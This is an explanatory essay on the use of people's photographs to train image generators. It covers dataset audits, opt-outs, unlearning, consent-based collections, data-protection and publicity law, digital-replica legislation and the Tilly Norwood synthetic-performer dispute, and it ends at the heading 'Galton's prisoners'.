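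Human Rights Watch found that the LAION-5B dataset contained links to photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children (*720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, 2024). One photograph showed two boys aged three and four in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, ages and the name of their preschool in Perth, none of which seemed to appear anywhere else online.

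According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), some of the pictures of children came from family blogs. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. One was a frame from a YouTube video whose maker had set it to "unlisted" so that it wouldn't appear in search results. The children had no say. Their parents may have agreed to a school newsletter or a family album, but could hardly have anticipated that the pictures would end up in LAION-5B.

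Human Rights Watch looked at less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than 5,900 pictures. The true number of children must be much higher, but nobody can calculate it from these counts without knowing how typical those pictures were.

LAION confirmed that its collection contained children's photographs and promised to remove the links. It also urged Human Rights Watch to contact the children or their guardians and encourage them to take the pictures off the public web. LAION (2024) later disputed part of the finding, saying that only some of the 399 links Human Rights Watch reported led to private information, but that it removed every match anyway. LAION is right that a picture left online remains available to the next collector, but many parents had no way of knowing there was anything to take down.

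### Opting out

An opt-out helps only people who know they are in a collection. Hugging Face, the website that hosts CommonPool's links, offers a search tool for checking. LAION has a takedown form for people who find their own picture, and promises in *Questions, answered* to remove confirmed entries from the copies it controls. A newer service, the Human Consent Registry, lets people state how AI may use their name and likeness, according to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*. It can work only if developers consult it.

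Website operators can object on behalf of everyone whose pictures they host by using a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs should not access, but programs can ignore it. CommonPool draws on archives from 2014 to 2022, and many sites did not start refusing AI developers until 2023.

Only photographers can use FFHQ's opt-out, not the people they photographed. The Flickr account's owner must tag the picture "no_cv" (no computer vision), restrict its licence, hide it or delete it, and then email NVIDIA with the account name. The teacher doesn't control the account, so she could only ask the photographer to do this.

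Deleting a photograph from Flickr doesn't remove it from FFHQ, because NVIDIA distributes its own copies. Harvey found that by August 2023, 7,734 of the photographs, about 11%, had disappeared from Flickr or become private but were still in FFHQ.

Collections of links handle deletion better, because a picture that its owner deletes drops out of later downloads. Anyone who downloaded it earlier still has it, however. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked.

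### Blurring faces

CommonPool's download program blurs faces unless the user turns this off. Hong and colleagues tested the blurring on 100,000 pictures and found 854 in which the program had missed every human face. At that rate, the whole collection would contain between 100 and 119 million such pictures. Most of the missed faces were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels, but some were clear portraits. Blurring also leaves the caption unchanged, so it can still name the person in the picture.

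Blurring faces has little effect on how well software learns to recognise things other than people. The team behind ImageNet, a large image collection for training software to recognise objects, found that blurring had a "minimal impact on accuracy" overall, VentureBeat reported. Accuracy fell mainly for objects near the face, such as harmonicas.

However, a model that learned to generate people only from blurred faces should produce blurred faces. Developers could still blur passers-by and keep the faces they need, if they accepted that the model would draw some blurred crowds. That would protect the man standing beside the teacher, but the teacher's face would remain visible in the training data.

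### Removing a picture after training

Deleting a photograph from a collection doesn't change a model already trained on it, as Human Rights Watch stresses in the case of the children's pictures. It adds that many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning, restrictions that a trained model can't account for.

Most individual photographs probably have little effect on the model. Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that a generator trained on many people would produce nearly the same faces if any one of them were left out. The concern is more serious when a model has memorised a photograph and can reproduce it. Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of training photographs from Stable Diffusion, though LAION later disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel.

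Developers can also withdraw the model. Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B and recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on it where feasible. PetaPixel reports that Runway, a company involved in Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain pictures. Retraining without those pictures achieves this exactly, but a developer can't retrain a large generator for every removal request. Dai and Gifford's generator avoids retraining by switching off the components that learned from a given person. But if each person's photographs are used to train half of its 22 components, every removal switches off about half of those still running. After five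 people, fewer than one component would remain on average, so the design is much better suited to experiments than to a public service.

Methods that need less computation adjust the model until it performs badly on the unwanted picture. Wang and colleagues used such a method to trace the influence of training images, but a model that performs worse on a photograph may still retain something from it. Even if unlearning removed every trace of the pharmacist from a model, anyone could still produce her likeness by giving the model a new photograph of her as a reference image.

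### Collections made with consent

Sony AI asked people for consent before including their photographs in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset it released in 2025 for testing whether software treats different groups of people fairly. Almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions learned about the risks before they agreed to take part, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents consent and fair pay as the alternative to collecting pictures from the web indiscriminately.

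*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* describes an expensive project. The team bought 28,703 pictures from three suppliers for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and kept 10,318 of them, so each usable picture cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost around $450,000 more, which raises the figure to about $74. Twenty-five members of staff worked on the project at least part-time.

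Studios can collect a lot of material from fewer people, as Microsoft did with its 511 scans and Ten24 did with its library of heads. They can also ask each person for consent.

Many photographs in stock libraries, which sell ready-made pictures, come with a model release. In this form, the person shown permits the photographer and later buyers to use the picture. Libraries generally require a release for advertising, but they also sell news and street photographs without one. The person shown usually gets a single fee for the shoot, if anything, while the photographer and the library earn money from later sales.

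### Renting out a face

In China, people can now license their faces to companies that make short AI-generated dramas. They upload close-ups from the front and side and full-length photographs from three angles, prove their identity, and choose a price and the kinds of production they will accept. Li (2026) reports in *Rent your face for AI dramas?* that an ordinary person's face costs about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video. Some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan, and professional actors can ask for several thousand.

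Platforms advertise high earnings for selling one's face to AI, but users report earning little, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026). One reason may be that producers rarely need an ordinary person's face. A drama company said it can create distinctive characters by refining prompts and picking the best results, and demand is mostly for celebrities and popular drama actors. This would make sense if a generator needs many faces to learn from but no particular face to invent a character.

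Checks on sellers can also fail. In *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), the Beijing newspaper 新京报 found faces on offer from 50 yuan, and minors' faces could be among them.

The terms may matter more than the price. Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer, warns that a single agreement could let a company use a face in several productions, train models on it or pass it on to others. Someone who thinks she has sold one appearance for 100 yuan may therefore also have supplied training data.

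### Old releases and changes of mind

Many people signed model releases before convincing image generators existed. Suppose the pharmacist had modelled as a student in 2005 and signed a release that allowed any use in any medium. A company could argue that training a generator is one such use, and that by taking the fee she accepted the uncertainty about how her photographs would be used. Buyers want broad releases because nobody can list every future use.

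The model who signed the release probably pictured her face on a brochure or a billboard. She could not have considered a machine that might reduce the demand for models, or set a price for helping to build one. The release is decent evidence that she accepted unexpected advertisements, but not that she agreed to train an image generator. If a company generated new pictures of *her*, the gap between what she signed and what she understood would be even wider. A stock library with current contact details could settle the doubt by asking her again.

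Consent is easiest to withdraw when no model has been trained on the picture. EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* reports that Sony removes FHIBE participants' images on request. FHIBE is a test set, so later tests can leave those images out. With training data, a person can stop future use of their picture, but a model already trained on it does not change. A fair agreement would explain this before people sign.

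### Are there enough willing people?

Replacing FFHQ's 70,000 portraits would cost roughly $2 million at FHIBE's price of about $30 per usable picture. A large company could easily afford that, and the new pictures should be enough to train a generator of still portraits as convincing as StyleGAN's.

Text-to-image models need far more pictures. The ten million or so pictures of people used for FireRed's model would cost about $300 million at the same price. For Qwen-Image, even the low estimate of 260 million pictures would cost nearly $8 billion. Pictures bought in bulk would presumably cost less, since FHIBE's have unusually detailed labels and come from all over the world.

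Existing stock pictures are a cheaper source. Adobe says it trained the first version of its Firefly generator on its own stock library, along with openly licensed pictures and pictures whose copyright had expired. In a study by Ivory and colleagues, viewers often took Firefly's faces for real, so a generator built largely on licensed pictures can fool people. But the photographer grants an open licence, like those on Flickr, so a picture can be licensed without the agreement of everyone in it.

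Developers wouldn't need consent for every picture in a training set, because most show no people. Karras and colleagues found that a face generator can start its training on photographs of dogs, so a company could train first on pictures without people, then add a smaller set showing people who had agreed. This might work well for portraits. It would be harder for crowds, sports and bad lighting, where the model needs many kinds of scene and every passer-by would have to consent.

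## What legal rights do people have over the use and imitation of their image?

Almost no one whose photograph helped to train an image generator signed an agreement about its use, so any rights they have come from general law. Data protection law requires a company that copies a recognisable picture of someone to justify doing so, even if nothing it later makes looks like her. Portrait and publicity laws apply when other people can recognise her in an image, even if its maker never had a photograph of her. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from running an advertisement with a hired lookalike of Jacqueline Onassis.

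Suppose a friend photographs the retired teacher on a beach during a holiday in Portugal and posts the picture on a public page. A developer's program copies the picture, and the developer trains a generator on it and millions of others. Two years later, a travel agency finds the same picture, gives it to that generator as a reference image, and publishes an advertisement showing her on a different beach, holding the agency's brochure. Nobody asks her about any of this. Her legal options depend on which act she complains about and where she and the companies are.

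### Collecting the photograph and training on it

In the EU, a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. An AI developer needs one of six legal bases to use such a photograph. One is consent, but developers who train on pictures from the web mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which doesn't require them to ask for permission.

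The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to apply this basis to AI models. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

To judge whether the developer needed the teacher's photograph, it is better to ask whether the developer could have used less personal data overall, for example by licensing portraits or blurring passers-by. The teacher might argue that her photograph was unnecessary because a generator trained without it would draw nearly the same faces, but that is equally true of everyone else in the collection, so the argument would rule out every photograph. When weighing the interests, a regulator would ask what she could reasonably have expected. She knew that her friend's followers would see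 the beach picture, but she probably didn't know that a developer would collect it.

Developers have done fairly well so far by relying on legitimate interests. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adult users' public posts. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, though, and Meta had told its users in advance and given them a way to object, whereas the teacher got no warning. The UK has kept most of the same rules, and its regulator concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only basis available for training generators on scraped personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI developers can use this basis.

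The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data. A photograph of a face falls under them only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. A folder of beach pictures doesn't meet that definition, but face embeddings computed to recognise people do, and a company that uses them for this purpose generally needs explicit consent. The definition is harder to apply to generators that create faces from embeddings, because their developers compute numbers that could identify people but can argue that they do it to draw faces, not to identify anyone.

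The teacher also has a right to object and, in some circumstances, to have her data erased. These rights are hard to use when the developer has millions of unnamed pictures. She would probably have to supply a photograph of herself for comparison. The quickest way to find her would be to compute face embeddings for the whole collection, but that would create the biometric data that the stricter rules are meant to limit.

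### Whether the finished model still contains her

If the trained model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers it, and the teacher's rights extend only to the training data. The EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and left national regulators to decide case by case. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant.

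Carlini and colleagues extracted near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, so the results of this test will probably differ from person to person. The teacher's single beach photograph is likely to pass, but a developer can't show that the whole model is anonymous by showing that the typical picture is safe.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend partly on who uses it afterwards. When the same company keeps using a model that contains personal data, the European Data Protection Board wants regulators to consider whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. A different company that deploys the model should first check how its supplier developed it. If the model is truly anonymous, the original breach doesn't affect whether its later use is lawful. Regulators can still penalize the developer for the training, and in serious cases can order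 it to delete the dataset or even the model.

American authorities have also used that last remedy. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But the United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so a private person there often depends on state law.

### Illinois and the measurement of faces

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known state law on faces, requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) concerned a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass. The state's supreme court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation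 itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case over its software that suggested whom to tag in photographs.

The same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan was a separate violation, which meant that a company that scanned its employees daily could owe billions. In 2024, Illinois changed the law so that a person can recover damages only once for repeated collection by the same method.

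The act excludes photographs themselves, so copying the beach picture isn't enough to break it. But several federal judges have accepted that it can cover measurements that software takes from a photograph. Preparing a training set can involve such measurements. StyleGAN's developers, for instance, aligned their portraits so that the eyes were always in the same place, which requires locating the features of each face. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court held that numbers computed from a face fall outside the act if they can't identify anyone. The act therefore probably wouldn't cover a record of where the eyes are in a picture, though it might cover a face embedding.

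A claim can also fail because of where the conduct took place. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft for downloading IBM's Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million faces with measurements. The collection included their Flickr photographs. In 2022 a federal judge in Washington state dismissed their claims because the relevant conduct hadn't taken place mainly in Illinois. If the teacher lived in Chicago and the developer's computers were in Oregon, she could face the same objection.

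In most other states, she would have little to sue over at this stage. Her friend might have a copyright claim because he took the picture. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of face pictures to build or expand a face recognition database. The ban doesn't cover a developer who collects the same pictures to train an image generator.

### Training on pictures that nobody may hold

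The most serious claims about training concern photographs and video of child sexual abuse. In a class action filed in federal court in California in 2026, victims allege that xAI trained Grok on such material, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*. The lead plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, was preschool-aged when the abuse began, and pictures of her have circulated online since at least the early 2000s.

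In the complaint, the plaintiffs infer the training partly from Grok's terms of service, which they say treat anything posted on X as training material. They reason that Grok was therefore probably trained on any abuse images posted there. They also allege that known digital fingerprints of Doe's images have been found in deepfakes made with Grok. Such fingerprints identify a file or close copies of it, so a match would be better evidence that somebody edited an existing picture than that the model was trained on it. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

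In a separate class action, the law firm Lieff Cabraser has made a similar claim against Stability AI, alleging that the company's open models were trained on abuse material and later became the basis for "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. Researchers did find links to suspected abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, which makes the claim plausible, but a link doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on the linked image. If the plaintiffs can prove their claim, the developers could not excuse themselves by saying the images were publicly available, because possessing them is a crime.

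### Making a recognisable picture of her

When the travel agency uploads the beach photograph, it needs a legal basis under data protection law, as the developer did. It could hardly show that its interest in saving money on a human model outweighs the teacher's interest in not appearing in its advertising, so in the EU or the UK it would need her consent. If her neighbour made the same picture to amuse himself and kept it at home, the GDPR would not apply, because it exempts purely personal activities.

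China's Civil Code generally forbids anyone to make, use or publish a portrait without the consent of the person shown. It defines a portrait as an external image, in any medium, by which others can identify a person. It also forbids infringing portrait rights by using information technology to forge an image. If someone licenses their portrait, a court must resolve doubts about the terms in their favour, and either side can end a licence that has no fixed term after reasonable notice. The lawyer's warning about vague agreements for AI dramas describes a real risk, but a court may interpret the vague terms against the company.

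Most American laws on people's images apply only when someone uses the image. The right of publicity began with a private person, Abigail Roberson. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that she found her portrait on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour, but lost her case in New York's highest court in 1902. After a public outcry, the state made it unlawful to use a living person's name, portrait or picture in advertising or trade without written consent. That statute still applies, and the person doesn't have to be famous. California has a similar one, which covers "knowing" use and awards $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use.

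Courts have interpreted "identity" broadly. Rijo describes how Bette Midler was able to sue Ford for hiring a backup singer to imitate her after she turned the job down, and how Vanna White, a game show presenter, was able to sue Samsung over a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. A company therefore can't avoid liability simply by generating the teacher's likeness from a description or from a double. If a generated woman resembles the teacher purely by chance, however, the teacher would struggle to show that anybody used her identity, and would almost certainly fail to show that they did so knowingly.

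The right of publicity also has gaps. One study that Rijo cites found that only 35 states recognised it as of 2020. A private person's financial loss is usually small, and in California the loser pays the winner's legal fees, so suing a travel agency over $750 might not be worth the risk. If the agency had used the beach photograph only for its pose and light, and had generated a woman nobody would recognise as the teacher, the teacher would have no publicity claim anywhere, though in Europe she could still complain about the upload.

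The UK has no general right of publicity. In 2015 the singer Rihanna won a case against a shop that sold T-shirts with her photograph, but only because buyers were likely to think she had endorsed them. Her claim depended on a commercial reputation, which a retired teacher, for example, does not have.

### Newer laws on digital replicas

| Law | Whom it protects | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
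|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Individuals, with rights that can outlast them | Unauthorised use of a voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to copy a person | In force since July 2024 |
| California, AB 2602 | Performers | Contracts that let a replica replace their work without describing the use | In force since 2025 |
| California, AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Digital replicas in films and recordings | In force since 2025 |
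| Denmark, copyright amendment | Everyone, including foreigners in the 2025 draft | Sharing realistic digital imitations | Bill introduced October 8, 2026 |
| United States, NO FAKES Act | Every individual | Producing or distributing unauthorised digital replicas | Through committee in June 2026, blocked on the Senate floor in September |

Tennessee's law is unusual because it also covers people who supply the tools for copying. According to Rijo, it applies to those who distribute technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. The small files that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai fit that description very well, since each was made to depict one celebrity. A general image generator probably doesn't, because it has many other uses.

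California law voids a contract allowing the use of a performer's digital replica only if the contract fails to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A separate California law on replicas of dead performers allows damages of at least $10,000, but it doesn't cover the heirs of someone, such as a teacher, whose face never had commercial value.

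The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country a right that currently depends on the state. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes it as a new federal intellectual property right, held by every individual, against people and companies that produce or distribute unauthorised replicas. Platforms would be liable for hosting a replica if they knew the person shown had not authorised it, according to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. The act would also override future state laws on digital replicas, according to the same summary, which is less welcome to some campaigners.

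The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass it in the full Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Both are Republicans, but they have long disagreed about how to regulate AI.

Denmark's bill has also taken longer than its supporters hoped. An early draft, translated in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), would have taken effect on March 31, 2026, and a later one on July 1. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared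 to speak. The bill would forbid people to share such imitations without consent, but not to make them, so the travel agency would break the rule only when it published its advertisement.

Denmark has put the new right in its copyright act. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, object that copyright exists to encourage creative work, and that nobody creates their own face for a reward. The fact that copyright owners already know how to get platforms to remove material is a weak defence of Denmark's choice, because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to deal with notices about any kind of illegal content. A Danish law on personal identity could use the same procedure.

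A bigger problem is that Danish law applies only in Denmark. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), points out that large platforms would only have to block the content there. If the teacher were Danish, her cousins in Malmö, Sweden, could still see the advertisement after it was blocked in Denmark.

### Publishing the picture

The strongest duties to remove pictures apply to sexual ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent. This includes "digital forgeries", which are computer-made or altered pictures that a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

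The act doesn't give victims a right to sue whoever made the picture. In January 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let them do so (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). In the meantime, victims have relied on other laws. Three people represented by Lieff Cabraser (2026) sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that others had used Grok to turn real photographs of them into child abuse images.

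Removing images after publication is a slow remedy when people can make them so quickly. An analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by CyberScoop, found that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year of 2026, or about three every second. Some lawmakers have therefore targeted the creation of these images. England and Wales have made it an offence to create a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, with a fine of $500,000 for each use. Elon Musk sued in July to overturn the ban, arguing that it violates free speech.

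None of this helps the teacher, who is fully dressed in the advertisement. In the EU, she would benefit from the labelling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and those who use a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that the picture is artificial. The act counts a picture as a deepfake if it resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Both duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the first duty until February 2027 for generators already on the market, but proposed no change to the second duty's date.

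A label identifies a picture as artificial but doesn't give an advertising agency permission to use a teacher's face, so a correctly labelled advertisement could still be unlawful. If a generated woman resembles no existing person, her face doesn't make the picture a deepfake, though the generator's provider must still mark the file.

The teacher may also want to act against the website that shows the advertisement. Section 230 generally protects American platforms from liability for what others post, but it has an exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a newsreader found that advertisers had used a security camera picture of her to promote dating services. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia let her claim against Facebook proceed because it treated the right of publicity as intellectual property. A court in California had earlier limited the exception to federal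 intellectual property. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right, so the exception would apply under either court's reading.

Online platforms in the EU have less protection from liability than they used to. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data, and should have checked advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. An advertisement that only showed a teacher on a beach wouldn't contain sensitive data in that sense, so she would still have to find it herself and complain.

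### Satire, news and research

People need to be able to depict others without permission, especially powerful people, who would rarely give it. In 2024 California restricted deceptive deepfakes of election candidates after Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Kohls sued, and a federal judge struck the restriction down in 2025 as a violation of free speech. The decision shows that a broad law may not survive a court challenge. It helps the travel agency less, because American courts protect commercial advertising much less than political speech.

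For works between those extremes, California's courts ask whether the artist has transformed the likeness into something new or merely reproduced it. A federal appeals court used this test in 2013 against a video game that recreated a college football player, Sam Keller, down to his height and jersey number. Realistic generators are at a disadvantage under this test because a picture that could pass for a photograph of a person usually changes little about their likeness. A crude caricature is safer because it changes the likeness more, even if it is also more insulting.

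Denmark's bill exempts satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Commenting on an earlier draft, the legal think tank Justitia objected that this condition makes the exemption unclear. A parliamentary question, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, took up Justitia's complaint that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Stampe told B.T. that drawing the line would be hard and that the courts would have to do it. She also mentioned hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that had misused a fellow politician's likeness. Those posts show why she wants the condition, since their makers could have labelled any of them satire. But cartoonists may decide not to publish a cartoon if only a court can tell them whether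 it is legal.

News and research also need exceptions. China's code lets reporters make and use portraits when unavoidable, and lets scientists use published ones as far as necessary. California's statute exempts news and public affairs. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the revised bill adds an exclusion for nonprofit libraries and archives and accredited nonprofit educational institutions. That would help a university that makes replicas to study how people detect them, though perhaps not a company doing the same work. Someone training a commercial product could not rely on any of these exceptions just by calling the work research.

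### When platforms remove too much

A platform that must decide quickly will make mistakes, and the law affects which mistakes it prefers. Suppose a complaint is justified with probability *p*. Leaving up a picture that should go costs the platform *L*, and removing a lawful one costs it *C*. It saves money by removing the picture whenever:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If *L* is $50,000 and *C* is $5, removal is cheaper as long as the complaint has more than a one in 10,000 chance of being justified, so a platform that cared only about money would have little reason to review the picture first.

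Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, critics including the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that false requests could be used to remove lawful material. The act protects platforms that remove such material in good faith, gives the person who posted it no procedure to object, and sets no specific penalty for false requests. Its defenders can answer that a sexual picture does most of its damage in the first hours, and that wrongly losing a lawful picture for a few days is usually a much smaller harm. That argument is persuasive for real requests about sexual pictures, but less so when a politician files a false one to remove an embarrassing but genuine photograph.

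The same defence is weaker for the NO FAKES Act, which covers every kind of replica, including political ones. Its sponsors have responded by adding a counter-notice, which lets people object when a platform removes their video. The platform must then restore the video about two weeks later unless the person depicted sues. Anyone who knowingly lies in a counter-notice risks paying $25,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. Manatt explains that failing to consider in good faith whether the video is a replica counts as a knowing lie. Even a satirist with a good case might therefore be afraid to object, and if the platform removed the video ten days before an election, it could come back after the vote.

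## What is owed to the people behind a face that belongs to nobody?

Likeness laws offer little to the people whose images are in the training data when a generated face resembles none of them. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer that caused a dispute in Hollywood in September 2025.

### The Tilly Norwood dispute

Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch comedian who runs the production company Particle6, introduced the character Tilly Norwood in a comedy sketch in July 2025. In September she told an industry meeting in Zurich that talks with talent agencies were well advanced (Smith, 2025, *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*). Her company planned more than 40 such characters. She predicted that the next cultural icons would be synthetic "stars who never tire, never age", Comics Beat reported.

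SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, objected on September 30 that the program behind the character had learned from the work of "countless professional performers" without permission or payment. It also said that producers would use "stolen performances to put actors out of work". The actor Mara Wilson asked why nobody had hired one of the young women whose faces were used to make the character. Van der Velden replied that the character was a work of art, "not a replacement for a human being", and that people should judge AI characters as their own genre.

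Particle6 says it developed Tilly "entirely from scratch", according to STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*. This could be true even if the union is right about the training data, because a designer can invent a character with a generator trained on real performers' work. The file name of one picture on Particle6's *Tilly Norwood* website suggests that someone edited the picture with GPT Image 2, a general-purpose image model. In its statement, the union did not name any of the performers whose work it said the program had used.

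Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actor, told STV News that one medieval-themed picture of the character looked strikingly like her. Particle6 denies using her image and calls the resemblance a coincidence. That is believable, because the character's face changes from picture to picture and each new version could happen to resemble somebody, but Monroe has no easy way to check.

Nobody had cast Tilly in a film by July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). The character's first feature, *Misaligned*, is Particle6's own production. Van der Velden says in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that her team has grown sixfold and she has hired actors, though one company's hiring shows little about jobs across the industry. Particle6 now calls the character an "awareness project" and wants rules on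 consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

### What the unions negotiated

SAG-AFTRA had already agreed on a price for synthetic performers in advertising. Lawyers for the advertisers describe the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025). A producer who puts a synthetic performer in a commercial with a human actor must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions on that amount and any of the usual fees for showing the commercial that apply. If a session fee were $1,000, the producer would pay $1,500 plus up to $352.50 in contributions. SAG-AFTRA says its terms remove the economic advantage of synthetic performers.

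However, if every performer in the commercial is synthetic, the contract only requires the producer to negotiate with the union over what contribution to make, "if any". Replacing the whole cast could therefore cost less than replacing one actor.

The union considered a similar charge for film and television, the "Tilly tax". A production would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources called this unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The contract members ratified in June 2026 instead says producers do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Producers must notify the union and bargain, and if they break these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed an actor's pay.

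The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but producers have to show it compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. This favours replicas, which have an identifiable person behind them who can refuse or be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That delay may deter producers as much as the damages do.

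These terms apply to roles that humans could have played, regardless of what data the generator was trained on. A producer would owe the same fee for a synthetic performer in a commercial even if everyone in the training data had volunteered. The fee therefore compensates for lost work, not for the use of anyone's photograph.

### New York's disclosure rule

Since June 9, 2026, New York has required advertisers who know that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer to disclose it conspicuously. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) sets a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. An advertisement for a film is exempt if it uses the character in the same way as the film does, so a poster for *Misaligned* could show Tilly without a label.

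The pharmacy's leaflet is a less certain case. The law covers characters that seem to give a "visual performance", and it is unclear whether a woman smiling in a still portrait is giving one.

The sponsors of New York's disclosure law said it would help viewers tell fact from fiction, according to MSK. The law doesn't entitle the people in the training data to payment or let them refuse the use of their images. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that it also doesn't expressly allow private lawsuits. Enforcement would therefore probably fall to the state.

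### The case for owing nothing

A developer accused of exploiting the people in its training data could answer that it would have built much the same generator without any one of them. The experiments on removing one person's photographs support this. The developer could add that nobody can recognise herself in the woman on the leaflet, and that painters also learn from the faces they see without paying anyone.

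The comparison with painters is persuasive in one respect, since a generator mostly learns general patterns, and nobody owns the fact that people with wide noses tend to have wide mouths. But a painter on a train doesn't copy her fellow passengers' photographs, and she finishes only a few portraits a year. A developer copies millions of files to build something that can produce portraits for every pharmacy in the country. Scale can change what an act does to people even when each part of it is harmless. It's harmless to notice a neighbour come home, but a company that filmed every front door in a city would know when everyone came and went.

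Critics also object that the product competes with the people whose images were used to train it. Stock models are most at risk, because a leaflet needs a pleasant face but rarely a particular one. But competition doesn't by itself mean that developers owe these people anything. A young actor who learned by watching films may take roles from the stars of those films without owing them anything. Synthetic performers would also take work from actors whose pictures no developer used. Competition is therefore a good reason to protect performers in general, but a weaker reason to pay the people in a training set.

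### Galton's prisoners

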